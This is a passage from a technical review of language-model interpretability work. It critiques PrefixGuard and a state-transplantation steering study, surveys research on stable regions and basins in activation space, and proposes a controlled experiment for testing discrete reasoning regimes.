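Harrasse and colleagues also built PrefixGuard, which uses the states to pick out promising reasoning. They estimated from past traces whether each state occurred more often in successful or failed ones. For a new problem, the reasoning model writes four openings, each up to a quarter of the token budget. PrefixGuard scores them, partly by how much time they spend in failure-prone states, and the model completes only the one with the best score. The model then writes some other solutions from scratch, and PrefixGuard selects the final answer using a second fixed score.

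The comparison method was self-consistency, which samples several complete solutions and takes the most common answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations, on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts.

| Model | Benchmark | Problems | Self-consistency | PrefixGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | GSM8K | 30 | 60.9 ± 3.1 | 68.8 ± 4.4 |
| | MATH-500 | 50 | 18.8 ± 4.4 | 25.5 ± 7.6 |
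| | MMLU-Pro | 49 | 22.4 ± 3.7 | 26.0 ± 4.8 |
| | SVAMP | 18 | 54.2 ± 8.2 | 58.3 ± 6.2 |
| Qwen 14B | GSM8K | 18 | 87.5 ± 4.2 | 91.7 ± 0.0 |
| | MATH-500 | 32 | 5.5 ± 3.4 | 10.2 ± 5.1 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 50 | 30.2 ± 2.3 | 28.1 ± 5.4 |
| | SVAMP | 21 | 87.5 ± 21.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K | 50 | 20.3 ± 3.1 | 20.8 ± 2.9 |
| | MATH-500 | 49 | 13.5 ± 2.3 | 16.7 ± 2.6 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 50 | 8.9 ± 2.7 | 9.9 ± 1.7 |
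| | SVAMP | 27 | 68.8 ± 6.2 | 76.6 ± 6.8 |

PrefixGuard did better in 11 of the 12 settings, by 4.5 points on average over all 12. The gain exceeds the larger of the two standard deviations in only three settings. But if the two methods were equally good and the settings independent, PrefixGuard would win at least 11 of 12 only about 0.3% of the time.

The largest gain, 12.5 points, is the least reliable. Four self-consistency runs with scores of 100, 100, 100 and 50 would produce exactly the mean and spread in the table, so one bad run may explain the gain. The 14B model's score of 91.7% on GSM8K, with no variation between runs, is impossible with the 18 problems listed in the paper's appendix, because 16 correct answers give 88.9% and 17 give 94.4%. The evaluation apparently used a different number of problems.

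It is also unclear whether the methods used the same amount of computation. Generating four quarter-length openings and finishing the best one can take as much computation as 1.75 full solutions, not counting the additional solutions. Harrasse and colleagues do not report how many additional solutions they generated or how many votes self-consistency used.

Even with equal computation, the result would show only that the states help to predict success. PrefixGuard learned from traces labelled correct or incorrect, whereas self-consistency uses no such labels. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels and activations, without discrete states. In a study by He and colleagues, activations early in a trace barely predicted which of several attempts at the same question would succeed, so the additional solutions and the final selection may matter more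 than the pruning.

### Nudging a base model towards the reasoning model's states

Transplantation does change the network's activations. Every 20 tokens, Harrasse and colleagues matched the base model's activation to the nearest of the reasoning model's states and looked up which state was most likely to come next. They then pushed the activation in the direction that this next state's rule predicted. With $p_k$ for the probability of moving to state $k$ and $f_k(z)$ for the position its rule predicts from the current embedding $z$, the change is

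$$\Delta z = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,f_k(z).$$

Here $q_k$ is the transition probability after multiplying the weight of the most likely state by $e^8$ (about 3,000) and rescaling. A linear decoder turned $\Delta z$ into a direction in activation space. The change to the activation had a length of 8 whenever the activation was longer than 10, however small $\Delta z$ was.

The reasoning models stay in the same state about 80% of the time, so the most likely next state is usually the current one. If the other four states each have a probability of 0.05, the calculation raises the probability of staying from 0.80 to 0.9999. The intervention therefore mostly favours staying in the current state and seldom imposes a switch typical of reasoning.

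The choice of layer is a more serious limitation. The pushes went into the last layer of each model, apparently into that layer's output. A change there affects the probabilities for the next token, but no later position can attend to it. The intervention therefore changes the odds for one token in 20 and can have a lasting effect only through the text the model writes, not through a persistent internal state.

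| Base model | Benchmark | Problems | Share solved with the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K | 50 | 0.60 |
| | MATH-500 | 49 | 0.24 |
| | SVAMP | 27 | 0.22 |
| Llama 8B | GSM8K | 30 | 0.46 |
| | MATH-500 | 50 | 0.33 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 49 | 0.28 |

A problem counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts is correct. The score without the push is zero in every row because Harrasse and colleagues selected only problems that the base model had failed eight times. Some of those failures were bad luck. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, and would then have a 57% chance of solving it in eight new attempts. If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a benchmark, new attempts without any push would solve 47% of the selected problems. The real figure could be much lower, but it is unknown because the paper reports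 no new attempts by the unsteered model.

Harrasse and colleagues also report no results for three controls: pushes of equal length in random directions, a plain steering vector, and pushes towards the wrong state. The wrong-state control made state forcing in small transformers informative. Random pushes are especially important here because only one of the eight attempts has to be correct, so a push could help just by making the attempts more varied. Results are missing for six of the 12 settings, including all those for the 14B model. The paper also doesn't report whether the push made the base model's states or transitions resemble those of the reasoning model.

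### What a regime predicts that a steering direction does not

If the controls succeeded, they would show that a direction in activation space affects behaviour, which researchers already knew. Activation steering adds a fixed vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream. Often $v$ is the average difference between activations on two sets of prompts, such as safe and unsafe ones. Steering can change behaviour even if the network has no discrete regimes.

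In a system with one resting point, such as $\dot{x} = -x$, $x$ returns to 0 after any push. The system $\dot{x} = x - x^3$ has stable resting points at −1 and 1, with a border at 0. If $x$ starts at −1, a brief push to −0.1 has no lasting effect, but a push to 0.1 or to 3 makes it settle at 1. If a model's regimes are discrete, a push should therefore have a lasting effect only when it crosses a threshold, and the model should settle into one of a few patterns whatever the exact size of the push.

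A threshold alone is weak evidence for discrete states. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proved for a simplified language model that the probability of a target concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases, and tests on eleven real models supported the theory. Converting log-odds into probabilities is enough to produce this shape, as with Carson and Reisizadeh's belief scores. For example, if the log-odds of a behaviour are $-6 + 3\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength, they increase in a straight line, but the probability rises from about 5% at a strength of 1 to 95% at a strength of 3.

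Pushing a model's activations very hard ruins its text, which limits tests of whether pushes of different sizes end in the same pattern. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, pushed activations along the output direction of single neurons. One neuron switched a model from English to Chinese, and another switched a different model from addition to multiplication. The switches needed a push roughly 30% as long as the activation, while pushes about 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the activation made Qwen and Llama models produce repetitive or scrambled text.

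### Stable regions and attracting basins

In *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found evidence of thresholds inside the network. They took an activation just after the first layer and moved it step by step from its value for one prompt to its value for another. The output hardly changed while the activation stayed within one region, then changed sharply at the border. Untrained models had no such regions, and the borders became sharper with training and model size. Similar prompts tended to share a region.

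Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, later examined which directions of push cross a border most easily. In six models, they found that small pushes had little effect. They then compared pushes along a meaningful direction, such as gender or wealth, with pushes along mixtures of two such directions. Pushes along mixtures had to be larger to have the same effect, which did not happen with random directions. Their typical fit implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% larger.

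*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) measured how a block of layers stretches or compresses the space around an activation. Real activations lay in compressed areas, or basins, with a stretched barrier between any two of them. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance generally had no barrier between them. English, Chinese and Greek text each had its own basin along the directions that separate the languages.

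They then used the basins to choose how strongly to push from English towards Chinese at each token. On general web text, the next token was still non-Chinese 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. On Wikipedia, the figures were 10.6% and 11.2%. This is better evidence than a threshold because the geometry predicted how far to push. However, other ways of adapting the strength to each token might also beat a fixed one.

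These basins describe what happens to one activation as it passes through the layers. If almost any two activations have a barrier between them, a reasoning trace must cross barriers constantly, so these basins are not operating regimes. The language basins are closer to operating regimes, because a text usually stays in one language for a long time. They would correspond to one chain of a factorial HMM, and other features could change while the language stayed the same.

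### What carries an effect after the push ends

Finlayson and colleagues also pushed the activations at only the first token of a reply to a harmless question into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused, and the activations at later tokens tended to fall in the refusal basin too. Those tokens were continuing a refusal already in the text, so this may not mean that the state itself persisted. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that brief steering can still affect the format of an answer after a long stretch of reasoning. It leaves open whether a lasting internal state or the generated text carries the effect.

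Editing the activation for a piece of text can override the text itself, at least for a specific value that the model needs at the next step. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes models trained to write down each state of a simple system as they update it. Editing the internal representation of one written state, without changing the visible text, made the model apply the next operation to the edited value.

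Other apparent signs of regimes have simpler explanations. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) found that changing activations at one step turned correct answers into errors in 58% to 67% of cases, but corrected at most 29% of wrong ones. The paper infers that errors have a deep basin and correct answers a shallow one, but almost any disturbance should do more harm than good, because there are more ways to be wrong than right. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes interrupt themselves and start again while the steering continues. It counted only explicit restarts, so it cannot show whether the activations had returned to an earlier pattern.

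A transformer can have more than one attracting pattern under special conditions. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) repeatedly fed Qwen2.5-0.5B a weighted average of its possible next tokens while keeping the rest of the context fixed. Jones proved that, at one setting, a cycle of two steps and a cycle of three both attract nearby starting points. Jones notes that ordinary generation is a different system because it samples one token at a time and its context grows.

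### An experiment on a long trace

To test all three predictions on a reasoning trace, a researcher could fit an HMM to many training problems and choose two recurring states, such as one for calculating and one for checking. On new problems, the researcher would wait until the language model had spent several sentences in the calculating state, judging only from activations up to that point. They would then push the activations towards the checking state's average for one sentence only. The language model would generate many continuations from the same point, with pushes of different strengths.

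The experiment should compare the push with no push, pushes of the same length in random directions, a push toward a third state, and a plain steering vector computed from sentences that a reader had labelled as checking or calculating. A reader who doesn't know which push was used would classify the sentences that follow. Timing provides a further test, as with the laser pulses in gustatory cortex, because the same push should change little if the model is already checking.

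The researcher should plot the log-odds of checking and the activations, because a gradual effect can look like a threshold when plotted as probabilities. If checking is a regime, then once a push is strong enough to cause a switch, a stronger push shouldn't make the visit longer, whereas an ordinary steering effect should generally last longer with a stronger push. For example, if the checking state has a self-transition probability of 0.9 per sentence, 59% of imposed visits should still be under way five sentences later, the same as for natural visits. In a regime, activations after the push should also settle as close to one of the fitted states as undisturbed activations do, instead of stopping at intermediate positions that depend on the push's strength.

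To separate the effect of the model's internal state from the effect of its text, the researcher would have the model read two continuations, one written after a push and one written without it. The model would read each continuation twice, once with the push applied at the original positions and once without. If the text written after the push has the same effect when the model reads it without the push, the text alone is enough to produce that effect. If the text written without the push leads to checking only when the push is applied during reading, the stored activations produce the effect.

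This part of the test needs two layers because, when the text is fixed, a push to one layer's output can affect later tokens only at higher layers. For example, the push could be at layer 15 and the HMM could use layer 22. A segmentation of layer 15 would show the state ending when the push ends, regardless of what happened at higher layers.

The experiment would also have to be much larger than the transplantation study. It would need about 135 independent problems per condition to detect an increase from 20% to 35% in the share of next sentences that check earlier work, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detection. Repeated continuations of the same problem make the estimate for that problem more precise, but they do not count as additional problems.
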